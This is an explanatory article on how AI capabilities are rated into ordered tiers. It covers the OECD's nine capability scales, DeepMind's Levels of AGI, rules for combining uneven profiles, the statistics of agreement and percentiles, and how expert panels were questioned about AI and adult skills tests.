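# Assigning AI capabilities to tiers: methods, expert judgement and reliability

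## What a capability tier table says

A capability tier table sorts what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, or might one day do, into ordered levels and gives a reason or source for each placement. In a well-known example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and more than 50 outside experts spent five years building five-level scales for nine human abilities, from language to handling objects, and rating current AI on each.

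Governments want such tables because officials have to act on AI and mostly cannot interpret AI test results. The OECD notes in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* that the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires regular monitoring of what AI can do. Some AI developers tie extra safety measures to capability thresholds. Labour economists can use the tables too. The OECD has turned its scales into an index of the gap between what current AI can do and what each occupation requires, but warns that the real effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and social choice.

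The OECD uses experts because many capabilities have no test. Language and vision have had benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for decades, but social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments. Experts fill the gaps in whatever evidence the OECD can find. They also advise on whether the existing tests are relevant and how to interpret the results.

### The basic terms

A *capability* is something an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The conditions are part of the definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on carrying capabilities over from one model to another, puts them into a formula. A model $M$ has a capability if

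$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \ge \tau$$

where $Q$ is the range of questions, $P$ the range of prompts (the wordings in which someone may put the task to the model), $m$ the score for each answer and $\tau$ the baseline. The average score has to stay clearly above the baseline, and small changes of wording must not undo it. Anyone who alters $Q$, $P$, $m$ or $\tau$ can make a capability appear or vanish while the model stays exactly as it was.

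The same paper separates capabilities that are latent in a model, which the right prompt can bring out, from those that are absent until someone trains the model for them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A failed test is evidence about performance, but it doesn't establish whether the system lacks the capability or the testers prompted it badly. A low tier based on failed tests is uncertain for the same reason.

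A *hypothetical capability* is one that no system has demonstrated at the time of rating. A *tier* is one step on an ordered scale of capability, and its *tier descriptor* is the text that states what a system must do to be placed there. Descriptors for hypothetical capabilities need to state their conditions as fully as any others. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, 2024) defines levels by how much an AI speeds up AI research labour. It counts the speed-up only after people have had a reasonable time (for example, six months) to work the system into their routines, with the system in broad use and the tuning and prompting methods held fixed during that time. Without these conditions, two people could observe the same system and have no way to settle a disagreement about its level.

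A *direct measure* is a result from testing an AI system: a benchmark score, a competition result, a controlled trial. The word "direct" promises a little too much. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference, because whoever reads it as capability already assumes some theory of how the two connect. The simplest theory, which most AI evaluations adopt without mentioning it, treats the observed score $\phi$ as a true score $\theta$ plus random error:

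$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

If the errors average out to zero, more testing brings the score closer to the truth. AI systems break that assumption. A rephrased question, a different sampling setting or a changed set of background instructions can push the score in one direction, so Jo and Wilson add a term for each:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the phrasing of question $i$, $h$ is the settings and $c$ is the context. Repeating the test under the same conditions reduces $\epsilon_i$ but not the other terms. Most benchmarks use a single wording for each question, so the tester cannot tell how large $s(x_i)$ is. "Direct" therefore means that somebody ran the system, and the resulting number still needs interpreting.

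Assigning a system to a tier is also a stronger claim than reporting its score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as an underlying property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and contrasts it with accuracy on one mix of questions, which is often a poor predictor of performance on new cases. Someone who places a system in tier 3 is predicting that it will also handle tasks of that difficulty that were not in the test.

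*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for collecting judgements from people with relevant knowledge. Baret recounts how the OECD project refined its procedure and discusses how many experts a reliable assessment needs, how to frame the tasks they judge, and how to combine and interpret their answers. An expert's *rationale* is the reasons and references they give for a rating.

### Three questions that one cell can confuse

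Readers could take a table cell that contains only "tier 4" as a description of today's systems, a forecast, or a claim that such a system could exist at all. All three readings are natural, and evidence for one is of little use for the others.

Tests of named systems show which tier today's AI systems have reached, with expert judgement filling in where tests are missing. The OECD's ratings cover only capabilities that the literature had already demonstrated as of November 2024. The OECD planned a separate exercise on future breakthroughs, in which expert groups would study the field's main research plans.

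A test of a current system provides at most a starting point for forecasting when AI will reach a higher tier. Forecasts also rely on trends, assumptions about whether those trends will last, and the probabilities that experts attach to dates. Another option is to describe several futures without choosing one. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios, which, according to the OECD's summary, range from stalled to accelerated progress and use the OECD's capability scales. The same scale then shows both a current rating and several possible ratings for 2030, and a reader who misses the column heading will mistake one for the other.

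A forecast must also specify which event it dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three events: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its deployment in widely used products; and the start of measurable effects on society. Language models largely drafted the report, which was produced for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, but only the computer scientist's forecast is about a capability tier.

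Deciding whether a hypothetical capability is possible at all requires an argument about limits. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, an older essay, makes such an argument and concludes that the limits of prediction do not seem to put a meaningful ceiling, in practice, on what any intelligence could achieve. This conclusion does not rely on benchmarks, and no benchmark could have refuted it, because even a long run of failures shows only that the systems so far have failed. A single sound demonstration, however, is enough to show that a capability is possible.

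Mixing the last two questions is especially misleading. Suppose ten experts are asked what year AI will reach tier 5. Seven give years around 2035 and three answer "never". If the table's maker averages the seven years and prints 2035, the table omits the other three experts' doubt, and the date holds only if they are wrong. Their doubt matters because Sarma and colleagues find that experts on human-level AI disagree about feasibility as well as timing.

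### One row and its fields

Here is a complete row for a made-up capability. The system, the test and the institute are equally fictitious.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Diagnosing faults in household boilers at a distance |
| Tier descriptor | From six photographs and at most ten written messages, names the fault in a common gas boiler that displays no error code, correctly in at least 80% of cases |
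| Tier | 3 of 5 |
| Confidence | 70% for tier 3, 25% for tier 2, 5% for tier 4 |
| Rationale | The system named the fault in 83 of 100 test cases. Heating engineers took all the photographs; householders' pictures would probably lower the score |
| Source | Heating Trades Institute, test report, with results case by case |
| System version | Model K, release 2.1, web search switched off |
| Date of rating | 14 March 2026 |

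Without the descriptor, the 3 is only a label, and nobody can check whether 83 correct answers are enough for that tier or whether a rival system belongs in it too. If the table gave the descriptor and the evidence but no tier, nobody could check whether the raters drew the right conclusion from them.

The confidence field shows how close the decision was. With 100 cases, a score of 83% has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the required 80% is less than one standard error away, even without counting any doubts about the photographs. Without the field, this narrow pass looks the same as a score of 99%. The OECD's table has a similar problem. It gives language a plain 3, and only the text of the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* reports that the experts put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at the threshold between levels 2 and 3.

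Confidence in a rating also differs from the kind of evidence behind it. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), records the two separately. An agent can earn a 3 for a strong mechanism, but if the only support is the developer's documentation, the rating gets the low evidence level E1. *AgentStripes* describes its evidence credit as only a ranking of how strong the checks are, not a probability that the rating is right. A table that needs that probability has to collect it separately.

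Readers of the boiler row need the rationale to learn that engineers took the photographs. Only then can they question whether the result of such a tidy test applies to ordinary households. Without the source, they would have to trust the raters about the 83, because they couldn't look up the cases or check that the test took place.

The system version is easy to leave out, but nobody can repeat the boiler test without knowing which release was used and that web search was off. Omitting the system is a bigger problem in a table that rates the whole state of the art. The OECD rates creativity at level 3 and names Google's game-playing program AlphaZero as an example of a system at that level, but its commentary calls language models typical level 2 systems. A reader who saw only the number would wrongly think the experts had placed chatbots at level 3.

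Without a date, readers can't tell which systems and tests the raters could have known about. The OECD's commentary discusses GPT-4o and a preview of o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. Someone who read those ratings undated in late 2026 would think they applied to the models' successors.

### Ordered, but not evenly spaced

Tier numbers only rank capabilities by how demanding they are, so doing arithmetic with them can mislead. Equal numerical steps may differ in difficulty and in how long they take to achieve. In the boiler example, tier 2 might mean naming the fault when the display shows an error code, and tier 4 might mean coping with rare or altered installations and recognising when the house is unsafe. One new release could be enough to get from tier 2 to tier 3, while getting from there to tier 4 could take many years if records of odd installations are scarce.

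Some scales have uneven steps by design. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), demand increases geometrically from one level to the next. If each level demanded three times as much as the one below (a factor chosen here for illustration), levels 1 to 4 would have demands of 1, 3, 9 and 27, and the step from level 3 to 4 would be three times as large as the step from 2 to 3. The paper also defines the levels separately for each of 18 capabilities, so a 4 on working memory and a 4 on understanding other minds both mean "high" but are not equal in absolute terms.

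Averages are the most sensitive to how tiers are numbered. Suppose system A is at tiers 2 and 4 on two capabilities, and system B is at tier 3 on both. Each averages 3. If the five tiers are renumbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20, which preserves their order, A averages 6 and B averages 3. If they are renumbered 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, A averages 5.5 and B averages 8. The ranking changes with the spacing between the numbers, even though the systems are the same. An index that adds or subtracts tier numbers, whether to rank systems or to measure their distance from a job's requirements, therefore needs a separate argument to justify that spacing.

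### Agreement and accuracy

*Agreement* is how closely different experts' ratings of the same item match. *Accuracy* is how closely a rating matches what someone later measures or observes. Two panels of five show the difference:

- Ratings 3, 3, 3, 3, 3; a later test finds tier 2. Agreement is perfect and everyone is wrong.
- Ratings 1, 2, 2, 3, 4; a later test finds tier 2. Agreement is poor and the middle rating is right.

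*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) had 52 AI experts rate how far current systems could automate particular work tasks. At least two experts rated each task, with further reviews to keep the spread of ratings small. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.539, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha is calculated only from the experts' ratings, without any test results, so it would have been the same if all the experts had overrated every task by the same amount.

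Experts who have read the same announcements and tried the same products can easily make the same error, in which case their agreement reflects their shared sources. Comparing their ratings with later measurements can reveal the error, though this may take a few months for an existing system. A hypothetical capability cannot be measured yet, so when a table rating such capabilities is published, it is possible to calculate how much the experts agree but not how accurate they are.

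## How tiers are defined and where their boundaries fall

An expert who puts a system in a tier usually applies someone else's definition of that tier, and the rating can't be more precise than that definition. A scale can define its tiers with percentiles that compare AI with people, or with descriptions of what a system at each tier does. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, used percentiles, while the OECD used descriptions, and the two schemes have different problems.

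### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Researchers disagree about what would count, and *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a series of levels instead of a single threshold. The paper reviews nine earlier definitions and sets out six principles. Levels should depend on what a system can do, not on its internal processes. This excludes consciousness as a criterion, since scientists have no agreed way of detecting it. A system can qualify through a demonstration without being released, because law or ethics may keep a capable system out of use. AGI requires the ability to learn new skills but does not require physical skills, although they add to a system's generality.

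The scheme classifies systems along two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it does at that level. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
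| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None yet |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, a Go program | None yet |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues called them Emerging AGI.

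"Levels of AGI" does not fully define the boundary of each general level, because it does not list the tasks and leaves open the share of them a system must pass. It says that share will probably be very high, though below 100%, but also that a system passing the majority can be assumed to have reached the level for practical purposes. A system that performs at the Competent level on 70% of tasks is therefore Competent AGI by the majority standard and Emerging AGI by the stricter one.

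DALL-E 2's placement shows why the missing tests matter. Morris and colleagues estimated it at Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But Expert requires reaching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which here should mean people who can draw. Outperforming most of the general public is no evidence of reaching that level. They also said DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work. They described all their example placements as approximate.

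Generality has only two values in this scheme. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. The objection is fair, because a program that only corrects commas and one that handles most of a law firm's paperwork could both count as narrow. But five levels have four boundaries, and setting each one requires the task list that Morris and colleagues did not supply.

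### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD had a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists write its scales. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, some judging the whole framework and others judging a single scale in their own field. Level 1 on each scale covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. For the levels in between, the core group looked for differences in kind, not just better scores.

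The Problem-solving scale illustrates such a difference. According to the OECD's descriptors, a level 2 system solves problems in fields such as mathematics or medicine when they are stated in the field's usual abstractions. A level 3 system solves problems stated in everyday language, and a level 4 system must identify the problem for itself in a complex social setting. If the problem involves a ladder against a wall, a level 2 system is given the forces and angles, and a level 3 system is given a story about a painter. A level 4 system notices, while people are busy decorating, that the ladder is about to slip.

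Many of the scales combine several dimensions into one rating. The Language scale has six: the handling of meaning, the modes (speech or text), the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. A system may be ahead on some dimensions and behind on others, so the OECD requires it to show most aspects of a level consistently and reliably. Large language models reached level 3 on Language under this rule because they had most of the level's other features, even though they reasoned poorly, could not learn as they went along, and hallucinated (stated false information as if it were true).

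Elsewhere the OECD gives a stricter version, in which AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, although any particular system may lack some. If a rater required individual language models to reproduce all aspects, the models' Language rating would drop to 2.

The expert group finalised these ratings in November 2024:

| Scale | Level | What AI could do | What stood in the way of the next level |
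|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Interpret and produce correct meanings in many languages | Weak reasoning, hallucination |
| Social interaction | 2 | Recall earlier exchanges, detect emotion from tone and context | In chatbots: no body, no sense of identity, limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solve problems stated in a field's own abstractions | Language models could take everyday wording but were too brittle |
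| Creativity | 3 | Produce valuable and surprising solutions | No intentions or self-assessment, little adaptability |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitor its own understanding and adjust its approach | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalise from stored knowledge to new situations | No step-by-step learning from contact with the world |
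| Vision | 3 | Cope with modest changes in lighting and objects | Large changes; no improvement from its own feedback |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handle varied shapes in controlled settings | Cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Do short, well-defined tasks in mostly static places | Multi-step tasks, reliable work with people |

No single machine had all nine ratings. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, language models led on Language and AlphaZero on Creativity. On Problem solving, older symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules and logic, reached level 2, while language models reached level 1. Machines with little in common can also get the same rating. ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO both got a 2 for social interaction, ChatGPT for its memory of what people had told it and AIBO for having a body, some perception of others and a basic identity.

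The numbers in the two schemes don't correspond either. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaZero level 5, Superhuman, because nobody can beat it at its games, but the OECD rates it only 3 on its Creativity scale. Both ratings can be right, since the first compares AlphaZero with human players and the second with the full range of human creative activity.

### Why every rating is a 2 or a 3

AI's ratings in the OECD's table cluster at levels 2 and 3, which the OECD describes as an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. Each scale lays out the main steps from past AI to full human ability, with the steps already taken at the bottom and those still to come at the top. Level 1 was by definition long solved, and levels 4 and 5 generally describe things AI could not yet do reliably, which left levels 2 and 3 for the AI of the time. The same method, used in 2010, would probably have put the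 AI of 2010 at 2 or 3 as well. Similar ratings for vision and language therefore don't show that AI is about equally advanced in both.

Readers can still learn something from the difference between a 2 and a 3 within one scale, because the descriptors define it. They would learn much more from comparing ratings over time, provided the wording stayed the same, but the OECD has to rate AI again first.

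The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026 to cover "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. It does not appear to have published updated ratings by early October 2026. The OECD also planned a standing expert panel, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, to answer monthly surveys on capabilities that public tests do not cover. It meant to recruit members in 2025 and start the panel in 2026, but it is unclear whether the panel has started.

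Other OECD work has built on the scales. Hobbs and colleagues, whose scenarios for 2030 draw on information up to October 2025, still use the late-2024 ratings to describe AI performance. They also report newer results that those ratings could not include. In a test of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders judged the leading system's work equal to or better than a human's 47.6% of the time. AI systems also performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad result might not change the Problem-solving rating at all, because Olympiad problems, though very hard, are usually stated in mathematical terms, and level 2 already covers problems in that form.

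The OECD's index of the gap between AI's capabilities and each occupation's requirements, published in May 2026, also uses the scales. The gaps are smallest for routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that people can write down as rules, and largest for jobs that need judgement in context, an understanding of other people, and responsibility. An out-of-date rating would carry over into such an index. If AI's true level on Language is now 4 but the index uses 3, the index will overstate the gap for every occupation that requires level 4 or above.

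### Where hallucination belongs

The scales differ on how hard hallucination will be to fix. The Knowledge, learning and memory scale puts the fix at level 5. The Language scale also puts critical thinking, a closely related ability, at level 5, but the Metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3.

If a chatbot could reliably distinguish what it knows from what it is making up, there would be a good case for moving it from level 2 to level 3 on Metacognition. Its Problem solving rating might also rise, because hallucination was the reason language models were too brittle for level 3. It would stay at level 3 on Knowledge because, despite having one feature of level 5, it would still lack the learning from experience that level 4 requires. A single improvement could therefore raise the chatbot's ratings on Metacognition and Problem solving but leave its Knowledge rating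 unchanged.

The OECD acknowledges the mismatch, attributes it to different views of how difficult the problem is, and says later versions may need to harmonise the scales. That would make the scales consistent but wouldn't show which view was right. The experts wrote the upper levels when no system reliably did what those levels describe, and they had to estimate without solid performance measures. Putting one undemonstrated ability at level 4 and another at level 5 is a forecast that the second will prove harder. If the second is achieved first, the levels are in the wrong order. Tiers based on percentiles avoid this risk because the 99th percentile is always above the 90th.

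### Turning an uneven profile into one tier

A system might score 4, 4, 2 and 3 on four abilities. Reporting a single tier for it in a table requires a rule for combining the scores, and three simple rules give three different results.

| Rule | Abilities that must reach the tier | Resulting tier |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | At least one of the four | 4 |
| Most abilities | More than half, so at least three | 3 |
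| Lowest score | All four | 2 |

The rules differ only in the share of abilities they require. Let $k(t)$ be the number of abilities on which the system scores $t$ or higher. Here

$$k(2) = 4, \quad k(3) = 3, \quad k(4) = 2$$

and the system's tier is the highest $t$ for which $k(t)$ is large enough. If exactly half the abilities are enough, the answer is tier 4. If the rule requires 90%, all four must pass and the answer is tier 2. This is why it matters that Morris and colleagues wrote both "majority" and "very high percentage": for an uneven system those phrases can be a full tier apart.

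The "most abilities" rule also depends on how the author divides up the abilities. Suppose one of the two abilities with a score of 4 is language, and the author splits it into reading and writing, each with a 4. The scores are now 4, 4, 4, 2 and 3, so three of five abilities reach tier 4, and the system moves up a tier without any change in what it can do. The other two rules give the same answers as before the split, but adding one new ability on which the system does very badly or very well can change their results.

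*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses the lowest-score rule twice. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and a system's score in each family is its worst result there. The system reaches a level only if it passes that level's threshold in every family. More testing can therefore lower a system's level but never raise it. The OECD relies on the same rule when it suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence.

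In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that shares three authors with *Levels of AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition, and plot where a system ranks among people on each one. They highlight two strong patterns, a score above the human median on all ten and a score at the 99th percentile on all ten. Requiring a given score on every faculty is stricter than the "most tasks" condition in *Levels of AGI* (2023). Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

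Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use the highest score. They propose three tiers of access to AI: broad access to systems for learning, registered access to more capable systems for research and development, and tightly controlled access to the most powerful. A system gets a tier indicator $T$ for each of four things: its capability $C$, its autonomy $A$, the stakes of the field it works in $D$, and its declared use and safety record $S$. The overall tier is

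$$T = \max\{T_C(C),\, T_A(A),\, T_D(D),\, T_S(S)\}$$

Suppose a homework tutor's declared use indicates tier 1 and its capability tier 2, but its ability to act on users' accounts for days without asking them indicates tier 3. The formula places the tutor in tier 3, and its educational purpose cannot lower that tier. The tier indicates how tightly to control the tutor, so reading it as a measure of capability would overrate the tutor.

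Errors in the ratings affect these rules differently. Suppose a system truly belongs in tier 2 on all four abilities, and each rating independently has a 10% chance of being one tier too high. The highest-score rule then puts the system in tier 3 with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. If each rating instead has a 10% chance of being one tier too low, the lowest-score rule puts the system in tier 1 with the same probability. Rating more abilities makes both errors more likely.

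The right rule depends on what the reader wants to decide. A household robot that has to see, grasp, talk and plan can do no more than its weakest ability allows, so its lowest score is the useful one. One strong ability may be enough for misuse. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. A lowest-score rule would hide that combination.

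Publishing the separate scores next to the tier the rule produces is safer than publishing the tier alone. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers document the mixture of levels. Hobbs and colleagues do something similar for imagined systems of 2030, giving variants such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI" their own sets of scores on the OECD scales.

### What makes a boundary usable

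A boundary has to be observable, so that two people who watch the same test can tell whether the system passed. Some of the OECD's examples for level 4 of Social interaction would work well, such as attracting a waiter's attention or choosing the moment to interrupt a group, because someone could stage them as tests. Level 5 requires "deep emotional understanding", and raters who saw the same conversation could argue indefinitely about whether a system had shown it. Examples also help only if a system that passes them is placed at that level. The Language scale lists dialogue as a typical task for level 4, yet the experts put ChatGPT, a dialogue system, at level 3.

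The tiers must also be in order, so that a system that meets one tier also meets those below it. Language models did not fit this order on the OECD's Problem solving scale. They could take problems in everyday language, a level 3 feature, but the OECD put them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. One such case may be an anomaly, but if many systems show the same pattern, the scale has probably combined two abilities that develop separately, and its designers should split it.

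A tier defined by comparison with people needs to specify which people. A program could translate from Portuguese into Finnish better than 99 of 100 randomly chosen adults and still translate badly, since hardly anyone speaks both languages. Among professional translators of that pair, the same program might be at the 20th percentile. The OECD admits that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The term "skilled adults" is more definite, but for drawing it could still mean art-school graduates or anyone who sketches at weekends. Burnell and colleagues specify a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For a specialised skill, the 99th percentile of that sample is much easier to reach than the 99th percentile of people who practise the skill, so a result on one scale does not carry over to the other.

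The human group's test conditions also matter. Burnell and colleagues want people to take the same tests as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people may use AI tools. If so, the 50th percentile will rise as the tools improve, and a system could drop a level without getting worse.

Nobody should move a boundary because AI has reached it, though this can happen without any intention to deceive. The OECD notes that researchers make the standard language tasks harder as AI improves, and that a task may then correspond to a different level. The OECD's method of building its scales also creates a temptation to move boundaries, because if AI reaches level 4 on most scales and the OECD applies the same method again, AI will return to level 2 or 3. Some rewording is necessary, certainly in the treatment of hallucination. If the OECD numbers each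 version and rates a few old systems under both wordings, readers can separate progress from redefinition. Changing a label does no harm by itself. Morris and colleagues, for example, renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept its threshold at the 99th percentile.

### The OECD's objection to percentiles

The OECD criticises existing definitions of superhuman AGI as abstract and hard to measure. It cites the Google DeepMind level at which a system "outperforms 100% of humans", which it interprets as applying across all tasks.

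The OECD is right about measurement. Suppose 1% of people can beat a system at some task. The probability that the system beats everyone in a random sample of 100 people is still $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Testers need 299 people to get that probability below 5%, and even if the system beats them all, the result shows only that it is probably above the 99th percentile. They would have to test the whole population to show that it outperforms everyone. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues avoid requiring systems to beat the best person in their sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

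The OECD's objection concerns "100% of humans", the top of the scale, and is much weaker at lower levels. Testers can estimate a 50th or 90th percentile from a sample of ordinary size once somebody has chosen the tasks and the people. Even the top level is workable for some narrow tasks. Chess has rankings and champions, so a program that beats the best players has in practice beaten everyone. Morris and colleagues also define superintelligence as doing a wide range of tasks, not every task, at a level no human can match.

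The OECD's own level 5 is no easier to test. It is supposed to represent human ability, but for Social interaction it requires "unlimited, adaptive social memory", and for Language it requires the ability to learn any language on the fly from small datasets. No human has either ability, so a system could match people in every respect and still not reach level 5.

The descriptions have the clear advantage that an official can understand them. "Solves problems stated in everyday language" gives an official some idea of what a system might be used for, which "90th percentile" does not do until somebody names the task. A single descriptor can both indicate a use and compare the system with people. The boiler example in the first section required a correct diagnosis in at least 80% of cases, a figure that was not based on a human comparison. Its author could give the same photographs and ten messages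 to a sample of qualified heating engineers and set the boundary at the median engineer's score.

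## How experts are chosen and questioned

When no test result shows whether AI meets a tier's descriptor, the makers of a table ask experts to judge. The answers depend a good deal on which experts they ask and how they word the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the OECD varied both while asking computer scientists whether AI could pass tests written for people. Its experiments are the most direct evidence on how well experts can rate AI capabilities.

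### Procedures for questioning a group

An organiser can combine expert opinions into one by calculating a result from the experts' separate answers, or by having the experts talk until they agree. Baret, Révai and colleagues call these methods mathematical and behavioural aggregation. Most established procedures mix the two.

In a one-off survey, each expert fills in a questionnaire without discussing it with the others. The organiser averages the answers, usually with equal weights, and reports their spread. Nobody can dominate the group, random errors partly cancel out, and the method is cheap enough for a large sample. But nobody notices when an expert has misread a question, and if only one expert in 30 knows of a system that already does the task, the other 29 answer without that knowledge.

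The Delphi method adds feedback. Experts answer a survey anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts revise their own. The rounds can continue until the answers settle. Suppose five experts put the chance that an AI system can read a gas bill at 10%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 90%. The summary includes their reasons, which show that the expert who said 10% had imagined a photograph of a crumpled bill, while the others had imagined a clean electronic copy. In the next round, all five can answer about the same bill. Anonymity protects the experts from a forceful colleague and from the wish to conform, but repeated rounds take up more of their time. Experts may also move towards the group's average just because it is the average, which improves agreement without improving accuracy.

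In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first work alone, answering the real questions and some "seed" questions that the organiser uses to measure how good each expert's judgement is. A facilitator then leads a meeting, usually online, mainly to make sure everyone understands the questions in the same way. Afterwards the experts estimate again in private, and the organiser combines the new estimates, giving more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions. The protocol guards against misread questions and against giving poor judges as much weight as good ones. However, it requires seed questions that predict skill on the real ones, which are hard to find, and experts may resent being graded.

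In the nominal group technique, experts also give private estimates before and after a discussion, but they meet face to face, they answer no seed questions, and their answers count equally in the result. Because they make their first estimates before anyone speaks, the first speaker can't set everyone else's starting point. Groups are small because the organiser has to bring the experts together.

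In facilitated group methods, such as the Sheffield method, experts work towards a single judgement that the whole group accepts. The facilitator has to cover every issue, draw in the quieter members, keep summarising what people have said and stop the group from ending a discussion too early, without introducing their own opinions. This approach suits complicated questions and experts from different disciplines, who may use the same word for different things. It depends heavily on the facilitator's skill. In a badly run meeting, members can talk one another into a more extreme or more confident view than any of them would have reached alone.

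The OECD had more than a hundred questions, which favours a survey, but they drew on several branches of computer science, which favours discussion. Baret and colleagues add that knowledge of current AI is scattered, so perhaps only one member of a panel knows the relevant system. After trying a facilitated meeting in 2016, the OECD mostly used a modified Delphi method, in which experts answered an online survey, discussed the results in an online meeting of three or four hours, and were then invited to revise their answers.

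### AI and the adult skills tests

The experiments began with the Survey of Adult Skills, an OECD test for people aged 16 to 65. It has 57 literacy questions about texts such as job advertisements and emails, and 56 numeracy questions, many of which use tables, charts, maps or pictures. About 250,000 adults took the tests between 2011 and 2018, so the OECD could compare ratings of AI with human results at each level of difficulty.

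| Date | Test | Experts | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Adult skills | 11 computer scientists | Two-day meeting; answers of Yes, Maybe or No |
| December 2021 | Adult literacy and numeracy | 11, six of them from 2016 | Survey with a five-point confidence scale, then a four-hour online meeting |
| September 2022 | Adult numeracy | 4 specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI | Revised instructions, survey, online meeting |
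| 2022 | School science | 12 from the OECD's core group | Survey and online meeting |
| 2022 | School science | 33 newcomers | Survey only |

Nobody had built an AI system for the adult tests, so the experts had to imagine one. In 2016 they settled on two conditions, which the OECD kept in 2021. The system had to use current techniques, meaning those researchers had already described well enough for others to know their capabilities and limits. A development team would receive details of the types of question, and would have one year and USD 1 million to build and refine the system.

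An expert who answered Yes under these conditions was predicting the result of an imaginary project that would finish a year later, not reporting something a system had done. The OECD presented the ratings as AI's current capabilities, but many described capabilities that were still hypothetical.

The OECD counted a question as solvable if more experts said yes than no, leaving out those who answered "Maybe" or "Don't know". The table gives the results from the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). The numeracy column for 2021–22 combines the 11 experts of 2021 with the four specialists of 2022.

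| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable by AI, 2016 panel | 55% | 80% |
| Solvable by AI, 2021–22 panel | 80% | 66% |
| Average adult's score | 50% | 57% |
| Average size of the majority, 2021–22 | 78% | 62% |
| Questions with two-thirds agreement, 2021–22 | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |
| "Maybe" and "Don't know" answers, 2021–22 | 20% | 12% |

The literacy result is believable. Large language models arrived between the two panels, and the experts said the questions resembled tasks language software already did. Even so, individual experts' averages ranged from 46% to 100%.

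The decline in numeracy is not believable as a trend, because AI can hardly have become worse at arithmetic and reading charts over those five years. A change in the panel's membership was enough to produce it. Among the six experts who served on both panels, the majority vote showed improvement at every level of difficulty, for example from 54% to 93% on questions of upper-middle difficulty.

The experts disagreed much more about numeracy than about literacy, but they answered "Maybe" or "Don't know" less often in numeracy, so their stated uncertainty did not signal the disagreement. A vote of 8 to 5 would give a majority of 62%, and a single vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable.

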